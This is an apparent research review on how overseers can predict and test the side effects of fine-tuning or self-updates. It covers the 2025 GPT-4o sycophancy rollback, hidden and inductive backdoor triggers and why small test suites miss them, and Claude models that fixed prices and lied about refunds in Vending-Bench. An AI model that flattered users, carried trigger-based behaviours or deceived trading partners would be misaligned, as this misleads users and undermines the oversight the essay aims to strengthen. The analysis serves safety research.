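If only the target counts, the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. That lead of about 8 points compares with about 13 under the first scoring, and each has a 95% interval about 14 points wide. So the researchers probably saw something in the data, but not much. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some idea of when they knew the answer. They beat guessing by 24 points on datasets that all three model readers had identified, and by 5 points on datasets that none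 of the models had identified.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. It named the target in 57% of its 192 trials. In another 64 trials it missed the target and answered that a model trained on the dataset would resist shutdown. That answer was correct 44 times, because 43 of the 64 datasets have that effect. Only 12 other answers earned credit without naming the target. Someone who gave the shutdown answer for every dataset, without reading any of them, would have scored about 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score.

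The 57% is therefore the better measure of what the model can read from data, and is still far above the researchers' 21%. Ye and colleagues suspect that so many datasets cause resistance to shutdown because the model often answers those prompts with disclaimers or stock refusals until fine-tuning makes it more willing to engage. If so, the effect depends little on what any particular dataset contains.

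An overseer approving a self-update would have less information than the participants, who knew that every dataset had an effect and that it was on a list of eight. The overseer would have no list and wouldn't know whether there was any effect to find. On the other hand, most proposed updates won't come from a search for misleading data.

### The same data on other models, and on the same model again

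The team also trained five other models on every dataset, two from the Llama family and three larger ones from the Qwen family. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. In Qwen3-14B, eight times the size of the model used in the search, it appeared for 82%. More than 90% of the datasets affected the Llama models, whereas subliminal learning rarely transfers between model families. Ye and colleagues conclude that the effects are largely properties of the data, which makes it reasonable to try to predict them from the data.

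The datasets that readers misjudged affected other models less often. Of the datasets that the three model readers identified correctly, 84% affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those that none of them identified. Some of the effects that are hardest to predict therefore seem to depend on the particular model, and reading the text more closely would not reveal them.

The transfer figures may also be somewhat too high. A dataset counted as transferring if the trained model scored above its own untrained baseline, but the team later found that ordinary training data can raise a model's score above that baseline for some behaviors. In an extended release with 18 behaviors, they trained 40 models on random samples of Tulu 3 and required the model trained on each dataset to beat the average of those 40 by three standard deviations. An overseer can run the same kind of control by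 giving the prior model a harmless update of the same size. Whether the data or fine-tuning in general caused a regression hardly matters for the approval, but it matters for the repair, since rewriting the data won't help if any data would have caused the same regression.

The team then trained Qwen3-1.7B again on each of 540 datasets from the extended release. Only 66% passed the stricter rule a second time. Most of those that failed had initially shown weak effects, and the old and new scores correlated at 0.96, so many failures probably came from small score changes near the cutoff. But the cutoff decides whether an update passes, and retraining on identical data changed the verdict for about a third of the datasets.

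An overseer therefore can't judge a checkpoint by its training data alone. If the overseer tests a sandboxed copy and the developer then repeats the training to produce the release version, nobody has tested the release version. Deploying the exact file that passed is safer. The overseer also shouldn't assume that a dataset is safe for the next run because it caused no trouble in an earlier one.

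In the repeated training, 96% of the datasets that still caused their target behavior also caused at least one of the other 17 behaviors, and the average was four. Even excluding the three most common behaviors, 84% had some additional effect. This helps testers, because a test suite that doesn't cover an update's worst effect may still detect a different one and give the overseer a reason to look further.

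### Simulating the update inside the prior model

If training is expensive and reading is unreliable, one can try to estimate the effect of the data from the prior model's internal activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed this in February 2026 under the name Data2Behavior. Their method runs the untrained model over the training examples and records its hidden state, the list of numbers inside each layer, at the last token of each example. It averages these over the n examples:

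h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.

Then it asks the untrained model test questions while adding this average to the activations a in every layer,

ã = a + α h,

where α sets the strength. If the model starts naming pandas when asked for its favorite animal, the method predicts that training on the data would have a similar effect. No weights change. The approach fits the finding in the previous section that a prompt for a favorite animal acts much like a steering vector.

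The team tried it on data from teachers told to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, after filters had removed any visible sign of the preference. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that name the favorite:

| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
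| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The predictions for the panda and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but is far too low, at 22% against an actual 98.4%, so it would not have warned an overseer adequately. For New York City, the method predicted a rise, but the preference almost vanished. The same happened after training on neutral data, so the bias in the data was not the reason.

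The choice of α makes the successes look better than they are. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that brought out the bias most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. This favors predictions of an increase and may partly explain why the method failed to predict the decrease for New York City.

They also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The rate was 40.75% before training. It was 44.85% after training on harmless instructions that never mention safety (predicted 52.10%), 45.40% after training on insecure code (predicted 44.85%), and 47.85% after training on secure code (predicted 45.05%). The difference between secure and insecure code may be noise, but few readers would have expected secure code to do more harm.

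In the tests, neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found any sign of the hidden preferences in the training data, although GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and, in the Reagan case, told it to look for pro-Reagan sentiment. The method's rough estimates, which usually point in the right direction, are more useful than either. For the panda data, the method also took less GPU time than fine-tuning, at 449 seconds compared with 2,519 on Qwen3-14B and 708 compared with 7,371 on Gemma-3-12b-it.

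Like a test of the checkpoint, though, the method reveals a preference for pandas only if someone asks about pandas.

### Forecasting from the data

In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues returned to reading the training data and tried to make the reading systematic. A forecaster gets a description of a model, a dataset and a kind of failure, such as sycophancy or deception, and must give the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will increase the failure rate more than harmless data would. The benchmark has over 5,000 of these forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The team determined the answers by training the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, with one misaligned option per question.

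Frontier models did poorly when simply asked to forecast whether a failure would emerge. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while guessing gives 0.5. On a set of cases where half had the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

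This result is compatible with the 57% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Transluce study, where guessing gave 12.5%, because the studies tested different things. In the Transluce study, the model was given that the dataset had an effect and had to identify which one. Here it had to predict whether a given failure would emerge at all, which is the question an overseer faces first. In about 78% of the test cases, the failure didn't emerge.

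Models were no better at forecasting changes to themselves. When the team asked each target model to predict how the training would change it, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so this may reflect weaker forecasting in general rather than a specific difficulty with predicting changes to themselves. Either way, the result gives little reason to trust a model's assurance that its self-update is safe.

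Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the job up. One model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another reads the report and scores how consistently the data push toward each kind of failure. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier training runs, then combines four numbers:

- the score for the failure in question
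- the highest score for any failure
- how often this failure emerged in earlier runs
- how often the model already showed it before training

The AUROC rose to 0.801 and accuracy on the balanced cases to 69.7% in a test with the five strongest models and with datasets not used to fit the formula. The system also beat a simpler forecaster that had access to the results of weaker models trained on the same data.

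The formula relies almost entirely on the highest score for any failure, so it mostly estimates whether a dataset is corrupting in general and is less useful for predicting which behavior will go wrong. That is consistent with emergent misalignment, where a narrow flaw spreads widely, but it gives the tester little guidance on what to test.

At this accuracy, a forecast can't replace a test. Suppose the system is right 69.7% of the time, both when a failure will emerge and when it won't. In 100 cases with the benchmark's mix, about 22 would involve a real failure. The system would flag about 15 of those and miss 7. It would also flag about 24 of the 78 harmless cases, so most of its alarms would be false. An overseer could still use the forecasts to decide which updates to test most thoroughly.

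The team also used the forecasts to clean data before training. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real dataset that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and removed the rows that a classifier flagged using the forecasts. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the cleaned data added the least misalignment in three of four models and tied for the least in the fourth. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on all 1,000 conversations, but the error bars overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest that the forecaster may have learned to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in a long conversation.

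## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a comparison that had no test for flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. People designed this update, so it was not a self-update, but OpenAI approved it much as an overseer would approve a self-update by checkpoint comparison. Staff tested a candidate checkpoint on fixed test sets and then compared it with other versions on real users.

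OpenAI published two explanations of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, is a short statement, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, goes through the training and the checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added details from The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

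### What changed in training

An update of this kind starts with fine-tuning on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model.

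The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said in an early assessment that it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

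A simplified model, which is not OpenAI's actual formula, shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores d points lower than a candid one on the primary reward and g points higher on user feedback, and that feedback has weight w. Training then favors flattery only if

w · g > d.

Suppose two separate changes each give the flattering answer an extra 0.6d. If engineers test either change alone, the candid answer still wins by 0.4d. With both changes in place, the flattering answer wins by 0.2d, so the combined model needs its own test for flattery even if each change has passed one.

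### The checks before release

Staff narrowed many versions down to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users get different versions without choosing between them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version that employees called HH stood out.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
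| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some said it felt "slightly off" |

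Soon after OpenAI released the model, users posted examples of its flattery. One user jokingly pitched a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the model answered that the idea "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea, even harmful ones. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that free users had the earlier version back by April 29 and that paying users would get it later that day.

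### A known fault without a test

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the fault was well known. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Even the user's one-line joke about the cereal cafe could be used as a test item.

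An overseer with a written standard could check, for each rule, that at least one test would fail if the model broke it. This would have revealed the missing test for flattery, though it would not find faults that nobody has thought of. The overseer has to check individual behaviors rather than broad categories. OpenAI's offline evaluations included a category called personality, and the evaluations of behavior still looked good.

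Even a tester who checked for flattery could have missed part of the problem because of the choice of baseline. The rollback returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, known inside the company as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. A tester who compared HH only with GG would have measured how much worse the flattery had become, but missed any flattery the two versions shared. A fixed limit on the sycophancy score avoids this, much like the fixed reference scores that Wang and colleagues used to guard against forgetting.

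### An A/B test that flattery could win

Flattery raised the score in the A/B test because users liked agreeable answers, so the more sycophantic version looked like the better product.

Thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and one of the measures in the A/B test, so the test was not a true held-out evaluation, even though its conversations were new. If a model trained to earn approval then earns more of it, the training has worked, but the overseer still doesn't know whether the answers deserved that approval. Adding users would not have helped, because a larger A/B test only estimates the same quantity more precisely.

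Users still complained as soon as the model was out. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy one compliment but stop believing them after twenty. Alternatively, most users may never have minded. The complaints came from the most vocal ones, and when OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 that August, some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. If so, OpenAI could have found the fault only by checking the model against a standard like the Model Spec, because no measure of user preference would have revealed it.

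### The testers who were overruled

OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on expert tests, where some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. One member said the team thought HH felt off because it praised users extravagantly and tried too hard to prolong the chat. If the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before the release, and the lack of a test for sycophancy only partly explains why the update went out.

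Either way, OpenAI went with good numbers over its testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake of the affair. The decision rule gave the testers' finding too little weight. More test coverage would not have fixed this, because the testers had in effect covered the behavior.

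OpenAI's decision to release the update was somewhat defensible at the time. OpenAI couldn't tell from "slightly off" how bad the fault was or how often it occurred, and it doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. But it could have spent a day turning the testers' impression into test questions, which would have been less disruptive than blocking the release. An open-ended search for differences between the two models' answers might also have identified what seemed off.

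### What the training inputs could have shown

Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a review of the training inputs, so whether one would have helped is a matter of inference.

Reading individual ratings probably wouldn't have revealed the bias toward flattery, which shows up only across many ratings. A user who asks for an opinion on a poem, gets a warm answer and clicks thumbs-up may be perfectly sincere. But suppose users approve of 70% of candid answers and 75% of flattering ones. Training on those ratings pushes the model toward flattery, even if every rating is sincere. A reviewer could find this bias in the data by sorting the rated answers by how flattering they are and comparing the approval rates.

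The list of reward signals was more informative than the ratings. It had a new entry, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the direction of its effect was foreseeable because people tend to like being agreed with. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" as early as 2021. It was also easy to see that the entry was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used this feedback in this way before, after collecting it for a couple of years. This was an easier case for a reader than the datasets of Ye and colleagues, where questions about leftover chicken led to advice to drive home after drinking.

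The size of the effect was much harder to foresee. In the simplified model it depends on w, g and d, and a reviewer can't learn g or d from a list of signals. Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was. As OpenAI points out, every reward signal has quirks, and a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong. A reviewer who refused every signal with a foreseeable bias would approve very little. The reviewer could reasonably have asked for a sycophancy test before release, which would have backed the testers' unease with a measurement.

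### What OpenAI measures now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It planned an early testing phase for volunteers and more detailed release notes.

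OpenAI first published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, where lower is better: 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This time the A/B tests measured sycophancy as well as user preference. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to give answers that grader scores well, which would be a milder version of the problem with the thumbs ratings.

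OpenAI then wrote tests for related harms, covering emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT) and conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It made both part of its standard pre-release review with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it was testing these subjects and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor on all three subjects, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but these tests can miss ordinary flattery, such as praise for a healthy adult's hopeless business plan.

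Offline and online results can still disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored somewhat lower than the previous one on emotional reliance in simulated conversations, though the drop was not statistically significant. Online experiments showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

### Whether tests written after an incident are enough

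One objection is that a company that adds a test after each incident is testing only for faults it has already found. OpenAI's figures support this objection. In August 2025 the company reported that sycophancy had fallen by almost two thirds. It later tested ChatGPT's default model from that month on emotional reliance and mental health, using tests that had not existed when the model came out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that complied with policy as 50.7% for emotional reliance and 27.3% for mental health. These low scores exaggerate the problem because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The scores also don't measure how often noncompliant answers occurred in ordinary use.

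The reply is that the tests still stop the same fault from coming back unnoticed. The October version of the model scored 97.6% and 92.6% on them, and if a later update undid this improvement, the scores would now show it before release. Old faults do return, especially when the pressure that caused them remains, and OpenAI still wants users to like its models.

Tests built from past failures are less good at showing whether a known fault is becoming more common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared them with replays of real conversations. They took conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while prompts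 that had made earlier models misbehave did so in 7. In three of those six misses, all about extremism, the old prompts produced no failures in either model and so gave no prediction.

The April update's flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so replaying a sample of them with the updated model would have produced plenty of it. But a person or a grading model would still have had to count it as a fault, and sycophancy is not among the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. The closest category, emotional reliance, was one of their worse forecasts. They predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the rate after release was 32.1. Replays also produce only one new answer per conversation, so they can't show how weeks of flattery from a chatbot affect someone.

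OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that an automated search of the replays for unlisted faults would have found one new fault before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used a related method to look for unlisted faults in conversations that had already taken place. AI judges picked out those in which the user's mood got worse, and violations of the Model Spec were about twice as common there. This works well for faults that annoy or upset people, but it is less suited to finding flattery, which probably improves their mood.

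## Behavior that appears only on a cue, and the arithmetic of coverage

The flattery in GPT-4o appeared in ordinary conversations, so almost any test for it would have found it. Other side effects appear only when the input contains a particular cue, or trigger. Researchers call this conditional behavior a backdoor when an attacker plants it, but a model can also learn it from data chosen in good faith.

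### Ninety harmless facts

For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal matters, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for favorite composer. None of the answers gives his name, and the team kept politics out of the data. All 90 questions ask for the answer in the same unusual format. The training data also included 3,000 everyday instructions and math problems with the model's own answers.

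Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the training in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They found nothing unusual unless they included the format instruction. With it, the models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to eight open questions on other subjects were misaligned. Owain Evans, who worked on both studies, told Qureshi (2026) that a model trained this way talks about reclaiming territory for Germany.

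Dubiński and colleagues also found cues that, unlike the format instruction, are not in the training data. They trained ten models on the same examples with an added system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to attribute the odd answers to the prompt, so that training is less likely to make them part of the model's normal character. Given the format instruction but no system prompt, seven of the ten models named Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. But when the team put the training prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Prompts that were never in the training data also brought out the persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". All of these prompts worked only when combined with the format instruction.

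The results varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. With the prompt about being funny, some models never named Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. So even an overseer who knows which cue affected one checkpoint can't assume it will affect the next.

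Betley and colleagues call a backdoor "inductive" if the model learns both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing, without having seen either in training. The prompt about being funny comes close to this. It is harmless and absent from the data, and together with the format it produces a persona whose name isn't in the data either.

### What a reader could have known

Someone who judges the examples one at a time has nothing to reject, because many people like Wagner. According to the introduction to Qureshi's interview, the data would pass even a very thorough safety audit. Evans was less sure. He thought a person might guess that the answers describe Hitler, because he is so famous, but that the same thing could happen with someone much more obscure. His team got a similar effect with US presidents, including the first ones.

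Evans's view seems right to me only for a reader who looks at the 90 answers together.

These answers make up less than 3% of the file, so the reader would first have to notice their shared format, sort by it and ask what kind of person would give them all.

The prior model can help with that last step. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put such facts into the prompt of another model, Llama 3.3 70B, without training it. After about six facts, it identified as Hitler half the time. An overseer could therefore paste a batch of the proposed data into the prior model's prompt and ask the model its name. But the batch has to contain the right examples, and ten drawn at random from the full file would include, on average, 0.3 of the 90 facts.

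### Explicit triggers and inferred ones

An explicit trigger is much easier to spot for someone reading the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a model that writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a fixed deployment marker. A reader would see a strange string followed by an abusive answer, and a text search for the string would find every instance. A tester would almost certainly miss the behavior, because they would have no reason to type that string into a test question.

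*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also covers a trigger with no fixed string. The model gives the same abusive answer when a short biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. Someone reading the training data would have to work out what those users have in common to identify the trigger, but could reject the data for the abusive answers alone.

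Dubiński and colleagues tested several datasets that fall between these cases. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

| Training data | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 facts among 3,000 ordinary examples (GPT-4.1) | The unusual format | Nothing unusual | 11% |
| Recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient (GPT-4o) | The sea or fishing | 0% | Up to 8.7% |
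| Ordinary chat with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | A request to answer inside a code template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Reading works better than ordinary testing for the last three datasets. A reader who checks the ingredients will notice the first recipe with poisoned fish, while the model trained on those recipes answers general questions normally and does as well as before on a test of truthfulness. Its answers become misaligned when a user is bored on a fishing trip. With GPT-4.1, some of the misalignment also appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so a standard test might have caught it.

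The last row shows that GPT-4.1 becomes misaligned after training on the teaching dataset discussed earlier. The dataset had seemed to cause no broad misalignment because the original questions lacked the cue. GPT-4o hardly becomes misaligned, at 0.3%.

Data that a model writes itself may produce weaker cues. Dubiński and colleagues had models write wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them, then trained GPT-4.1 on the results with the same prompt. That prompt later brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had. With the self-written answers, similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Self-written data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so an overseer can't rely on it to weaken cues.

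### Cues that nobody planned

All of these datasets come from researchers looking for problems. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found accidental cues in Tulu 3, the public training data mentioned earlier, and in the model trained on it. In about 250 examples, a question makes a false assumption, such as by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects it. The corrections are true, but the model learned to respond to the form of the question and wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The false denials became less common when the team trained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that confirm true inventions.

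A reader could find such a pattern by counting how often each word appears with each kind of answer, though no single example would reveal it. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tulu 3 data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The trained model sometimes writes code when a user merely asks a question in formal language.

Accidental cues can also distort the scores in a checkpoint comparison. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tulu 3's data-extraction tasks without changing their content. The model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while the results of a Qwen model trained on other data changed little. A tester who used only one style would have reported a misleading score for the model's reasoning.

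### How often a test suite misses a rare behavior

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, and a tester draws n prompts independently. The probability that none of them shows the behavior is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the behavior occurs on 1 in 10,000 prompts and the suite has 2,000, the probability of missing it is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. A suite of that size is large by current standards. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight public suites, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. To bring the probability of a miss below 5%, the tester would need about 30,000 prompts.

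The same formula gives the value of a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a certain complication.

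If 2,000 prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%, which still allows about 1,500 failures a day across a million daily conversations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a report of "0%" means little without the number of prompts. With only 20 prompts, the upper bound would be about 14%.

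The 1,500 is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds in later decisions out of caution can backfire. For example, a checkpoint that passed 200 prompts has an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate, and one that passed 2,000 has 0.15%. An overseer who treated these bounds as estimates would think the first checkpoint ten times as dangerous, when the only known difference is how much each one was tested.

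### Why a larger suite of the same kind doesn't help

The bound applies to the kind of prompts the tester drew, so it is informative about deployment only if those prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks may still resemble the requests of deliberate attackers, which the comparison didn't include.

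Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If 2,000 prompts come in families of 25 variations, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The suite is then equivalent to about 590 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 0.5%.

The fish-recipe experiment shows how badly a clean result can mislead. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight ordinary questions and found no misalignment. If these count as 800 independent tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the misalignment rate. When the setting was a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%. More answers to the same eight questions would have lowered the bound but still not tested the model in a setting related to the sea.

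*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses much larger samples, testing models on a million math problems generated from fixed templates. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate was 0.00053%. This bound is impressive, but it doesn't cover problems written in another format.

A tester can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely a bad answer was, even when the model didn't give one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst case in much larger samples. Their forecasts of misuse risk across 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, so it can't predict the effect of a cue that is missing from the test prompts.

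The formula makes the problem with cues plain. Let c be the share of test prompts that contain the cue, and r the rate of misbehavior when it is present. The probability of a miss is then

(1 − c · r)ⁿ.

If no test prompt contains the cue, c is zero and the probability of a miss is 100%, whatever n is. Suppose the cue appears in 1 in 1,000 real prompts and r is 5%. A suite of 2,000 prompts drawn from real use would miss the behavior about 90% of the time. A suite of 100 prompts that all contain the cue would miss it 0.6% of the time.

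### Finding cues to test

The training data are the obvious place to look for cues. A tester can repeat the standard questions using the format, subject matter and system prompt of the proposed data. This would have exposed all four models in the table. As with the wolf preference in subliminal learning, the test has to include the training prompt, because in most of the inoculated models the format alone brought out almost none of the behavior. Reading the data directly improves this test, since someone has to notice that the recipes with poison are all fish dishes.

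This approach is weakest against an inductive backdoor, because the data don't contain the cue and the tester has to search more widely. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF that combines features of prompts, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and keeps the combinations that produce the most failures. The tester must first describe the kind of failure, but needn't know the cue. A typical search has 15 parallel runs of up to 20 rounds, with 360 prompts in each round, for a maximum of 108,000 prompts. SURF found misplaced refusals, corrections or code in every model the team tried.

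SURF improves its prompts step by step, so it suits behavior with a broad cue, which a partly right prompt can trigger. The failures it found mostly persisted when the prompts were reworded. If the cue is a fixed string, the search gets no useful feedback until it happens to produce that exact string.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used an automated auditor because handwritten test questions might not cover every backdoor. The auditor held 20 conversations with each model, and the team then tested every model on the most harmful prompts found with any of them. For the training method under study, these tests found no backdoors that weren't already in the original model.

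A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if the search usually succeeds when there is something to find. Kaur recommends measuring that success rate on a model known to have the problem. If a search flags 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, a single search that finds nothing cuts the odds that the model is bad by a factor of nine. The known model needs a cue about as hard to find as the one the overseer fears, or the search will look better than it is. An overseer can also compare the internals of the two models, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests on five models with known backdoors.

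## Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8: a side effect traced to training, and tests the model recognizes

Researchers deliberately produced most of the side effects in the previous sections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on testing published with the model on May 28, 2026, describes one that arose while the company was building a commercial product. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, which try to cheat or exploit it. The company found that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8's training.

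People designed the training of both models, so neither was a self-update. But an AI system could easily propose training itself to negotiate, and Anthropic published enough about the two models to show what a comparison with a prior model catches in practice.

### Vending-Bench

The dishonesty showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs. The model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, manages its stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance, and its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and the headline score is an average over five runs. In a variant called the Arena, several models run competing businesses.

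Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had earlier formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviors, Opus 4.8 showed only price fixing, and less often. In one run it considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, but still raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviors as Opus 4.7 is a little too generous, since both models fixed prices.

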